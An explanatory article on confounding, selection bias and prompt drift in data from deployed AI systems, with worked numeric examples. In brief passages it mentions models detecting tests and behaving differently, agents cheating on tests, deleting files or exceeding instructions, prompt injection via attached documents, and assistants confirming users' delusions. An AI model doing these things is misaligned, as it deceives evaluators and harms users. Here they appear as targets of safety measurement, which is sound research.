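# Confounding and missing counterfactuals in data from deployed AI systems

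## What would a controlled comparison show that a log of ordinary use does not?

A deployment log is a company's record of how people use its chatbot, coding assistant or other AI system. It stores real conversations, or sessions in which an AI agent works through a task with software tools, together with the name of the model that answered, its settings and any rating the user left. Researchers use these logs to estimate how often a system fails, to compare models, and to find out why a system's behaviour has changed. Comparing models depends on knowing what would have happened if another model had answered the same person, which statisticians call a counterfactual, but the log contains only what did happen. The comparison can also be confounded, because whatever led a person or a piece of software to pick one model may also affect how the conversation turns out. A plain comparison then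 mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the work it received. Both problems are older than chatbots. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used causal inference to predict the effects of changes to the Bing search engine's ad placement system.

Before a release, developers mostly test a model's safety on prompts that someone wrote by hand, generated, or picked because they are likely to cause trouble. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, finds three weaknesses in this practice. The prompts may miss uses that would trigger misbehaviour in a new model, they misrepresent what people ask, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Real conversations appeal to safety evaluators because they could reduce all three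 problems and are plentiful. The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

### Two models and one log

A hypothetical company has two models, A and B, and a log of 2,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. Its router, the software that decides which model answers each request, sent most of the easy tasks to A and most of the hard ones to B.

| Model | Failures on easy tasks | Failures on hard tasks | Failures overall |
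| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 32 of 800 (4%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |
| B | 4 of 200 (2%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) |

B fails less often than A on both easy and hard tasks. Its overall failure rate, in the last column, is about 1.7 times A's only because 800 of its 1,000 tasks were hard. If each model had handled all 2,000 tasks, with its failure rates on easy and hard tasks unchanged, A would have failed on 12% of them and B on 8.5%.

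Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) attribute it to a failure to recognise that the right analysis depends on what causes what. Medicine has made the same mistake. By their account, badly designed analyses led a generation of researchers and clinicians to believe that hormone therapy after the menopause reduced the risk of heart disease.

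*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death over five years. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk, so those who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who do not. A physician who relied on these records would withhold a drug that works, just as a developer who relied on the last column of the table would withdraw the more reliable model.

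### Potential outcomes and confounders

The potential outcome Y(a) of a task is the outcome it would have if model A handled it, and Y(b) is the outcome it would have under model B. Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For any one task, the effect of choosing A rather than B is Y(a) − Y(b), which is 1 if only A would fail, −1 if only B would fail, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. The log contains only one of the two values for each task, so nobody can calculate the effect for a single task from the log.

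Averages are easier to get at. The letter E (for expectation) stands for the average over all the cases that the question is about, and the average effect is

E[Y(a) − Y(b)] = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)].

In the example this is 12 − 8.5 = 3.5 percentage points: using A for everything would produce 3.5 more failures per hundred tasks than using B for everything. The comparison in the last column of the table is a different quantity,

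E[Y | A handled the task] − E[Y | B handled the task] = 7.2 − 12.4 = −5.2 points,

where the vertical bar means "among the cases in which". The average effect concerns the same 2,000 tasks under two models. The log comparison sets 1,000 tasks against 1,000 other tasks.

An average effect can be zero even when the effects on individual cases are large. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 in which ten people would die if everyone received a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Similarly, two models may have the same rate of policy violations, but the violations may occur in quite different conversations.

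A confounder influences both which option a case receives and how the case turns out. In the example, the confounder is task difficulty. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, has three arrows here: from difficulty to the choice of model, from difficulty to failure, and from the choice of model to failure. The developer wants to measure the effect shown by the third arrow. But difficulty also creates an association between model and failure, and the overall failure rates in the log combine the two.

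A real log may not record the confounder. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, draw a graph in which an unrecorded "user state" affects both which model a person uses and the score its output receives. For example, a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries more favourably. Similarly, a developer's familiarity with a codebase may affect both which assistant she uses and whether its patch works.

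Splitting the data by everything the log records can itself produce a wrong answer. The same numbers in the table could describe short and long conversations, with a coin toss deciding which model each user got. In that case the model would partly determine length, since B would have produced four times as many long conversations as A. The overall rates of 7.2% and 12.4% would be the correct comparison, A would be the better model, and the split by length would be misleading. Hernán and colleagues describe a real case of this error. Among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not, which can make smoking look protective. Smoking affects birth weight, so an analyst should not adjust for birth weight. To tell whether a column is like difficulty or like birth weight, an analyst needs to know how the tasks reached the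 models and what happened afterwards, which the figures don't show.

Selection bias is distortion that arises when the cases in the data are not a fair sample of the cases the question is about. Results from a log of paying customers may not hold for free users, even if the company assigned its models to those customers at random. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use the term more narrowly, for samples in which the way observations are included creates a false association between option and outcome. They cite AI laboratories that privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score, which therefore partly reflects the number of attempts. They add that some older literature also counts confounding as selection bias.

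### What random assignment adds

If a coin flip instead assigned each of the 2,000 tasks to A or B, regardless of difficulty, each model would get about 500 easy and 500 hard tasks. A would fail on roughly 120 of its 1,000 tasks (20 easy and 100 hard) and B on roughly 85 (10 easy and 75 hard). The difference between the two failure rates is 3.5 percentage points, which is the average effect. In the graph, random assignment removes the arrow from difficulty to the choice of model. It also removes any arrows into that choice from causes that nobody recorded or thought of, which splitting and sorting the data cannot guarantee.

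Random assignment makes groups exchangeable, meaning that which option a case receives is independent of its potential outcomes. Hernán and Robins give the example of a randomised trial in which the assistants misread their instructions and give the treatment to the group meant to receive the placebo. The conclusions would not change, because the groups differed only by chance. Both an experiment and a log leave one potential outcome per task unobserved. In the experiment, however, chance determines which outcome is missing, so the tasks that A handled can be used to estimate how it would have done on the others. In a log of ordinary use, exchangeability has to be assumed, and König and colleagues point out that observational data alone cannot test that assumption.

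Chance still affects a randomised comparison. With 1,000 tasks per model, a 95% confidence interval around the 3.5-point difference would run from roughly 0.8 to 6.2, and a larger experiment would narrow it around the true difference. If the router keeps sorting tasks as before, a larger log only makes an analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 200,000 logged tasks, the analyst would be very sure that A fails 5.2 points less often than B.

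This is why statisticians distinguish identification from estimation. Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, unlimited data would determine the causal quantity sought. Estimation means approximating that quantity well from the available sample. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that judges other models' answers and favours long ones. Without unbiased human labels to compare with its scores, the effect of a design change on real users is not identifiable, and collecting more scores only makes the biased estimate more precise.

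An analyst can also identify the difference between the models without an experiment if the log records difficulty and difficulty is the only confounder. The analyst compares the models on easy tasks (a gap of 2 points) and on hard tasks (a gap of 5), then weights the two gaps equally because the full log is half easy and half hard. The result is again 3.5 points. However, the analyst cannot establish from the log alone that difficulty is the only confounder.

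The calculation also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each option being compared. If the router had sent every hard task to B, the log would contain no evidence about A on hard tasks. A's failure rate over the full mix could then be anywhere from 2%, if it never failed on a hard task, to 52%, if it always did. Overlap is harder to achieve as the analyst accounts for more features, because each combination of features must include tasks sent to each model. An experimenter who assigns every task by coin toss ensures overlap, because any task could go to either model.

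Two further conditions apply to both experiments and logs. First, the option one case receives must not affect the outcome of another, as it might if two coding agents were editing the same files. Second, an option must not come in versions that lead to different outcomes. For Hernán and Robins, "the effect of a heart transplant" has no clear meaning if the patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another. The same problem arises if a model runs under one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message) on Monday and a different one on Friday.

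### Three kinds of question

A log of ordinary use can show how often something happens in that traffic, such as what share of last month's conversations contained a policy violation. Hernán and colleagues call this "description", and it needs no counterfactual. It does need a fair sample and a reliable grader, meaning a model or person that labels each response. In the example, 7.2% correctly describes how often A failed on the tasks it received. The figure is misleading only when someone compares it with B's 12.4% to decide which model is better.

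Ordinary prediction also doesn't require counterfactuals, but a factor that predicts an outcome doesn't necessarily cause it. Hernán and colleagues note that an earlier hospital stay helps predict which heart-failure patients will die, but this doesn't imply that keeping patients out of hospital would reduce deaths. Similarly, long conversations might predict violations without causing them. The expected failure rate of an unreleased model is a harder case, because it looks like a descriptive figure but is a forecast of what would happen if the model handled traffic it has never received.

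In routine engineering work, developers need to know whether one model is better than another on the same cases, which is a question about E[Y(a) − Y(b)]. The main example in Frauen and colleagues is a router much like the one above, designed to balance the quality of answers against their cost. The developer has a log of queries, the models that the old router chose, and an outcome such as a preference score minus a penalty for delay. If the old router gave harder queries to larger models, the larger models' averages understate how good they are. The developer needs the average outcome that each model would have achieved if every query had gone to it. A new router that learned from the raw averages could send hard queries to the models least able to handle them. The same paper describes questions of this form throughout the development process, including what a new source of training data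 would add, whether a different prompt template would help, and how many documents a system should retrieve before it answers.

Suppose that A served all users in May and B replaced it in June, with the figures in the table as before. Failures rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, distinguish the effects of causes, which standard methods can estimate, from the causes of effects, which in general have no clear definition for a particular outcome. They still defend the search for causes as a way to check a statistical model and find new hypotheses. In practice, an analyst who wants to explain the rise has to break the question into comparisons that estimate the effects of causes. B would have failed on 4.6% of May's tasks, and A would have failed on 16.8% of June's. The new model therefore reduced failures by 2.6 percentage points on May's tasks or 4.4 on June's.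 The shift towards harder work increased them by 7.8 points with B in place or 9.6 with A. The net rise is 5.2 points either way, but there is no single correct figure for how much of it the harder work caused, because the choice of model matters more on harder tasks.

After a harmful output, safety teams ask whether the training data, the reward that the model learned to pursue, or something else caused it. Frauen and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour alone may not reveal the cause, since two different reward functions can lead to identical outputs in training and very different ones in new circumstances.

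### Running the same input again

A doctor cannot both give a patient a transplant and withhold it on the same day. The nearest thing in medicine is a crossover experiment, in which one person receives the two options in turn. According to Hernán and Robins, this reveals the effect on that person only if the earlier treatment leaves no trace and both the treatment effect and the outcome without treatment are the same in each period. People seldom meet these conditions, but a language model can come close. Its weights stay fixed, a fresh run carries no memory of the last one, and if the log preserves everything the first model read, an analyst can give exactly the same input to a second model. Because models produce text partly at random, one response is not enough to establish the failure rate for that input, but the analyst can repeat the run until the rate is clear.

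Replay, which means generating new responses to logged conversations, can therefore supply part of the missing counterfactual with some computing time. In the example, running A's 1,000 tasks through B would produce about 46 failures, compared with A's 72, and the router would not explain the difference because both models would have handled the same tasks.

Jin and Syrgkanis separate generating an output from scoring it. Running model B on a logged prompt can establish what B would have written in place of model A's response. If the outcome is a property of the text, such as whether it contains instructions for making a weapon, a grader can read the new response and fill in the missing value. If the outcome is how satisfied the user was, or whether she acted on the advice, the rerun cannot supply it, because she never saw the new response. Jin and Syrgkanis instead take their unbiased scores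 from a small randomised experiment, and their proof covers only a single exchange. Williams and colleagues accept the same limit when they regenerate only the next response and discard the rest of the conversation. In a longer conversation, each message from the user depends partly on what the model has just written. If A complied with a doubtful request that B would have refused, the user might have responded to the refusal by rephrasing the request, arguing or giving up, but the log contains only what she did after A complied.

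## Which users, tasks and conversations end up in the data?

Suppose a nurse photographs a prescription to check whether the dose is safe. A researcher using a chatbot company's data will see her question only if the nurse uses that company's chatbot, takes this question to it rather than to a pharmacist, and has an account and settings that let the company store and analyse what she sent. Some studies also need her to have rated the answer. Each of these conditions affects which cases are in the data, so each can cause selection bias. Either the nurse or a router also chose which model replied, and that choice can confound a comparison between models.

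### Who adopts the product, and who stays

Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users of its Claude models to samples of their sessions for the June edition of the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude. Roughly 30% of these users worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 12% of the users were women. The survey may exaggerate some differences, because people chose whether to complete it and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. But the computing share is close to that group's share of all Claude use. A failure rate calculated from such data therefore describes a group in which programmers are heavily overrepresented.

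Different companies' products also attract different users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude was undermining its users' judgement. They expect the rates to differ at other companies because models respond differently to the same request and because different models attract different people. Comparing two companies' logs measures both effects together.

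Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) notes that people in some poorer countries use Claude for more complex work than people in richer ones. It attributes this to early adopters, who tend to have technical, high-value uses and still dominate the figures in countries where few people have adopted Claude.

Anthropic also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's assessment. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 once Anthropic also accounted for model, use case and country. The longer-standing users may have learned how to get good results, or they may have been more skilled from the start. They may also be the people for whom Claude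 happened to work, since the data exclude anyone who signed up a year ago and left. Anthropic acknowledges all three possibilities.

A gap of that size could arise just because less successful users leave more often. In a group of 100 new users, half might succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If nobody improves, but 45 of the first half and 15 of the second are still there after six months, those 60 will average 75%. That is 5 points better than a new group with the original mix of users, and comparing the two groups on identical tasks would not remove the difference. Following the same people from their first week would give better evidence of learning, as long as the models had not improved in the meantime.

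### Why harder work goes to stronger models

A stronger model usually costs more or uses up a subscriber's allowance faster, so people save it for work they expect a weaker one to struggle with. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai users could choose among three classes of model, with Opus the most capable and Sonnet the default. Anthropic found that Opus handled 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of their educational ones. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai for each extra $10 an hour that US workers earn for a task, and by 2.8 points on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

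Anthropic suggests that programmers may notice Opus's better results, that people may use Sonnet for simple work to avoid reaching their usage limits, and that most educational tasks may be easy enough for Sonnet. A user may also switch to Opus after Sonnet fails, which would give Opus a task that has already proved difficult.

Even a split this mild distorts a comparison of overall failure rates. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20% of hard tasks and 4% of easy ones, and half of all tasks are hard. If the first model gets 55% of the hard tasks and 45% of the easy ones, and the second gets the rest, the first will fail on 12.8% of its tasks and the second on 11.2%. This false gap of 1.6 points is small, but wages and subject areas are only rough guides to difficulty, and users may sort their work much more sharply within a single subject, sending a routine bug to one model and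 a baffling one to the other.

The choice of model also depends on the product. In the June report, Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 10% of those in ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its agent products. A plain comparison of Opus with Sonnet is therefore partly a comparison of coding agents with chat. Anthropic faced this problem when it measured, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much users left to Claude's judgement. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. Among conversations that Sonnet served, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the difference in models could not explain most of the original gap.

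Automatic routers deliberately sort requests by difficulty. The GPT-5 system card describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Which model received a request therefore depended partly on how well each model was likely to do, and the routing rule could change from week to week. After a user reached a usage limit, smaller models handled the remaining requests, so heavy users' later requests ended up in those models' logs.

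A router's choice of model is easier for an analyst to account for than a person's. The company can record the router's inputs and the probability (called the propensity) with which it chose each model, but nobody records why a person selected Opus.

Safety systems also move conversations between models. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could switch a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. The Decoder reported that users were not notified of the switch. Such a router would place a model chosen for its careful handling of distress in an unusually large number of distressing conversations.

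Claude Fable 5 has a similar arrangement for dangerous knowledge. When a classifier, a small automated model that screens requests and answers, detects a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's help pages, requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and text the user didn't type, such as a file or web page, can also trigger the switch. Flagged biology requests are therefore concentrated in Opus 5's logs. If graders found more dangerous biology answers there than in Fable 5's logs, the routing alone could explain the difference. Fable 5 never answers requests that the classifier always blocks, so logs of ordinary use can't show how it would have answered them.

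Users can change the pattern further, because Anthropic lets them turn off the same kind of switching for Opus 5. A flagged conversation then pauses, and the user can either reword the message or send it to a weaker model. One conversation may therefore contain answers from two models, and a rating of the whole conversation doesn't measure either model alone. The log has to record which model wrote each message. On the API, Anthropic marks automatic switches so that developers can identify them.

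### Which tasks people bring

People bring an AI system the work they think it can do. Managers made up 23% of respondents to the June survey, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other things, and many respondents named management and judgement as abilities that AI lacks. If those respondents are right, the log omits most of the management tasks on which Claude would have failed, and Claude's success rate on the few it received overstates its ability at management tasks in general. The imbalance seems milder among researchers. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and, by Anthropic's estimate, 27.6% of their time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

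Task choice also complicates the link between expertise and success reported in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Other classifiers used the same transcripts to judge whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. On the looser measure of at least partial success, the figures were 77% and 91–92%.

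Skill probably explains part of this gap. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so the gap does not arise merely because experts do more valuable work. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

However, these controls are coarse. Two people may repair code of similar value in the same month, one in a program she wrote and the other in a program he has just inherited. She will seem more expert and also have the easier job. The expertise rating applies to a person at a particular task, so it partly measures how well the task suits the person.

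Differences in who keeps using Claude Code could widen or narrow the gap in success between novices and experts. Of the novices' troubled sessions, 19% failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If those novices then stop using Claude Code, the novices who remain will be unusually successful, and the gap will shrink. If experts are quicker to leave after poor results, because they can do the work by hand, the gap will grow. Anthropic's listed controls do not include how long a person had used Claude Code, so its comparison cannot show whether these departures widened or narrowed the gap.

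Rating expertise and success from the same transcript creates a less obvious problem. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which may depend on how well the session was going. Another was what the user asked Claude to verify. An expert who asks for tests is rated more expert for asking, and is more likely to be credited with verified success when the tests pass, even if a novice's untested code works just as well. The looser measure of success doesn't require such evidence, so its gap of 14 or 15 points is better evidence of a real difference. Anthropic could reduce the problem by rating expertise from the user's opening message alone, before anything had gone right or wrong.

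### What the company may store and analyse

Except in one experiment with tool-using agents, Williams and colleagues used data only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use it to improve its models. They excluded several kinds of traffic altogether, and each exclusion leaves safety questions unanswered.

| Excluded traffic | Questions left open |
| --- | --- |
| Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history | Do people who want privacy ask for more dangerous or more personal help? |
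| OpenAI employees | How does a model behave inside the company that builds it, where staff may give it access to sensitive systems? |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Does the model mishandle confidential business information? |
| API | How does the model behave under other developers' system prompts, or when a script sends it thousands of requests? |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | How often does the model delete files, cheat on tests or exceed its instructions? |
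| Conversations with file attachments | Can instructions hidden in a document take control of the model? Does it misread images? |

The last exclusion was for technical reasons and would have removed the nurse's photographed prescription. Refusing to share data for training has much the same effect as using Temporary Chats, since people with something to hide or something painful to discuss may be more likely to refuse. The team also studied only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, although OpenAI says the fast model in the original GPT-5 system answered most questions.

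Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic. How far those rates are from the rates for all traffic depends on how many conversations were excluded and how often those conversations broke a policy, neither of which can be measured from the slice. If the excluded conversations were 30% of the total and broke a policy five times as often, a rate of 10 per 100,000 in the slice would correspond to 22 per 100,000 overall. The team checks its forecasts against later traffic from the same kind of slice, so this error would remain even if a forecast matched perfectly.

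Anthropic's Claude Code study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. A person is less likely to be watching what the agent does in those sessions.

Storage rules also limit how far back an analyst can look. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for a limited period, but keeps those rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues therefore had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate.

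### How ratings distort a failure rate

Suppose a model fails in 5% of 10,000 conversations, and users rate 20% of the failures and 2% of the successes. The rated set contains 100 failures and 190 successes, so 34% of rated conversations are failures. Users then start rating 30% of failures, perhaps because the company has made the thumbs-down button larger. The rated set now contains 150 failures and 190 successes, so the share of failures rises to 44%, although the model still fails in 5% of all conversations.

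The general rule is easiest to write in terms of odds, meaning the number of failures for each success:

odds of failure among rated cases = true odds of failure × (share of failures rated ÷ share of successes rated).

The true odds of failure here are 5 to 95, and the ratio in brackets rises from 10 to 15. If everyone rated twice as often, the ratio and the failure share would stay the same. An analyst who assumed the ratio was still 10 would wrongly conclude that the failure rate had risen from 5% to 7.3%. Counting the ratings would hardly help to tell the two explanations apart, because the proportion of conversations with a rating would rise from 2.9% to 3.4% if habits had changed and to 3.3% if the model had become that much worse. A dependable check is to grade a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone rated them.

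Frauen and colleagues list selectively observed outcomes among the obstacles to identification. An analyst has to ask whether the missing labels are ignorable, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, the chance that a label is missing doesn't depend on what the label would have been. User ratings rarely meet this condition, because a bad answer gives users a reason to rate it.

Looking only at rated conversations can also create an association between two unrelated things. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations are personal, the rest are about work, and 5% of each kind fail. Users rate 20% of the failures of each kind. They rate only 2% of the successes in work conversations, but 10% of the successes in personal conversations because they are grateful.

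| Topic | Conversations | Failures | Rated failures | Rated successes | Failures among rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 80 | 152 | 34% |
| Personal | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 20 | 190 | 10% |

Judging by the rated conversations, the model fails more than three times as often on work tasks as on personal matters. In a causal graph, arrows run from topic and failure to rating, but none connects topic and failure. Rating is therefore a collider, a variable that two arrows point to, and selecting cases by a collider can create an association between its causes. People had some reason to rate each conversation. Gratitude is a less likely reason when the conversation was about work, so failure is a more likely one. Selection does not always create this association. If personal topics had doubled the rating rates for failures and successes alike, 34% of the rated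 conversations in each group would have been failures.

### A rising trend among rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues describe a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort reality. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of a random sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The labelling process also filtered the data, because a screening model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. In validation, that model kept almost 90%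 of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment potential.

To measure the trend, the team graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

A shift towards riskier topics, such as relationships, explains part of the trend. But the rates also rose within the high-risk topics, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that topics alone cannot explain it. That check still relies on rated conversations, and a change in who leaves ratings could raise the rate within every topic.

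Signs of user vulnerability also rose, and the team could not distinguish between three explanations. People's lives may have become harder, but the team considers this unlikely because it would not expect a whole population's vulnerability to follow such a clear trend. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles. Or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models could cause that change even if the troubling conversations stayed the same. For example, if 500 of 1,000 monthly ratings are complaints about basic errors and 50 concern disempowering conversations, halving the complaints raises the disempowering share from 5% to 6.7%.

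The rise coincided roughly with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these models, noting that it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release. This is only modest evidence that the models were not the cause, since users can take time to switch to a new one. The team adds that a release can change who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave, which would make the model one of several interdependent causes.

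The December sample did not depend on ratings. If Anthropic drew a similar sample every month and graded it before the data expired, rating habits would no longer affect the trend. Users who had become more vulnerable would still be hard to distinguish from users who had become more open about their vulnerability, because their transcripts could look the same.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave conversations flagged for disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. They interpret the higher approval as a sign that people sometimes prefer such conversations, at least in the short term. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and the study has no ratings of responses these users did not receive. The higher approval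 could come from users who enjoyed being agreed with or from users who tend to approve of whatever they are given.

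## When prompts change over time, how can a change in the model be told apart?

A model's failure rate can rise even if the model stays the same, because people have started asking it for different things. This change in the mix of requests over time is called prompt drift. The mix is usually already changing when a new model is released, so comparing logs from before and after the release measures the combined effect of both changes.

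### Why the requests change

Prompts change partly because the users change. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. They also followed about 12,000 individual users and found that changes across the population were roughly three times as large as changes within a person's own history. People who joined later behaved differently from the start. The study may overstate the effect of newcomers, since it excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the three months before April.

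What looks like a new user may also be an automated script. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. Its later months contain huge spikes in traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these to large numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, so they dropped the data from September 2024 onwards.

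Williams and colleagues list other causes: seasonal patterns, world events, new applications, new tools and connections to outside services, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a company may use. For example, there might be more essays during exam season and more political questions during an election.

Users may also learn what a model can do and ask for more. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared WildChat prompts from different periods between April 2023 and May 2024, using a similarity score that is close to 1 for similar sets of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Sets from different periods scored 0.54 on average, against 0.96 for sets drawn at random from the whole collection, and similarity fell as the gap between periods grew. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves,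 later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. This could be because users had learned or because more practised users had arrived. The score also can't show whether the newer prompts were more likely to cause failures.

### Splitting the change in two

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests about a sensitive topic and 0.2% of all others. The sensitive topic grows from 5% to 10% of traffic, and the model stays the same.

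| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share before | Share after | Failures before, as % of all traffic | Failures after, as % of all traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Other | 0.2% | 95% | 90% | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| All | | | | 0.29% | 0.38% |

The overall rate rises by 0.09 percentage points, or about 31%, although the model behaves exactly as before on each kind of request. A dashboard that tracked only the overall rate would appear to show a serious decline in safety.

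The general formula needs two numbers for each kind of request, k. Let s be its share of traffic and f its failure rate, with a prime (′) marking the later period. Then

change in overall rate = Σ (s′ₖ − sₖ) fₖ + Σ s′ₖ (f′ₖ − fₖ),

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of request. The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the part due to behaviour within each kind. In the table, the first is 0.09 points and the second is zero.

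Now suppose an update between the two periods also cut failures on the sensitive topic from 2% to 1.5%. The overall rate would still rise, from 0.29% to 0.33%. The formula splits this rise of 0.04 points into 0.09 from the mix and −0.05 from behaviour, so the update helped.

An analyst could also measure the change in behaviour on the old mix, where the sensitive topic was half as common. The update then accounts for −0.025 points and the mix for 0.065. As in the earlier May and June example, both calculations are correct, so an analyst who reports only one should say which mix it uses.

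### Reweighting to a fixed mix

To follow a rate over many months, an analyst can choose one reference mix and calculate what each month's rate would have been under it. The analyst weights each conversation by its category's share of the reference mix divided by that category's share of the month's conversations. If the reference is the original mix of 5% sensitive and 95% other conversations, each sensitive conversation in the later period counts as 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5 of a conversation, and each other one as 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The reweighted rate after the update is 0.265%, which shows the improvement from 0.29%.

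Large weights make the result noisy. If a category made up 10% of the reference mix but only 0.1% of this month's traffic, each of its conversations would count a hundred times, and a few unusual answers could dominate the total.

Categories are useful here only if they separate requests with different failure rates. Sharma and colleagues found large differences between topics in their study of disempowerment. Software development, for example, made up about 40% of Claude conversations and carried minimal risk. If a topic like that carried no risk and grew from 40% to 50% of traffic, the overall rate would fall by a sixth without any improvement in the model.

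The analyst should assign categories from the user's opening message, which the model's answers cannot have influenced. The same version of the classifier also has to label messages from both periods, because an update to the classifier can otherwise look like a change in the traffic. Fixing the categories in advance prevents the analyst from trying several sets and keeping the one that gives the result they wanted.

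The outcome label can also depend on the mix of prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to judge whether users had completed their tasks, and completion rose over the study period. When people checked the WildChat labels, they found that many conversations labeled "incomplete" had no real task. In some, the user had only typed "Hi". The rise in completion could therefore mean that users were making more definite requests, and the researchers treat their measure with caution.

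Reweighting fails when the mix of requests within a category changes. Suppose the sensitive category contains everyday worries, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and crises, on which it fails 6%. If a fifth of these conversations are crises, the category's failure rate is 2%. If crises grow to two-fifths, it rises to 3%. An analyst who reweights by category would attribute this increase to the model, because the categories don't distinguish worries from crises.

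Finer categories would fix this example, but they soon leave too few cases in each category. A violation that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations appears about 20 times in a sample of 200,000. Across the thirty subject areas that Hicke and Tomlinson used, that averages less than one case each. One way to test the categories is to reweight two periods in which the same model ran with no changes. The two reweighted rates should agree, apart from chance. If they don't, the categories are missing something that affects the violation rate.

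The reweighted failure rate leaves out new kinds of requests because their share of the old reference mix is zero. Suppose a chatbot gains the ability to send email, and requests to do so soon make up 8% of traffic and fail 3% of the time. They add 0.24 percentage points to the overall failure rate, almost as much as the entire original rate of 0.29%, but they add nothing to the reweighted rate. Nothing in the old log shows how the earlier model would have handled them. The analyst should report such requests separately, with their share of traffic and their failure rate.

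### How much rates move under one model

Williams and colleagues compared changes in misbehaviour rates within each deployment of a GPT-5-series model with changes between one deployment and the next. They used weekly rates, excluding weeks with unusually small samples, and left out GPT-5.4 because its data did not cover a comparable part of its deployment. They measured each change as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a doubling and a halving both counted as 2.

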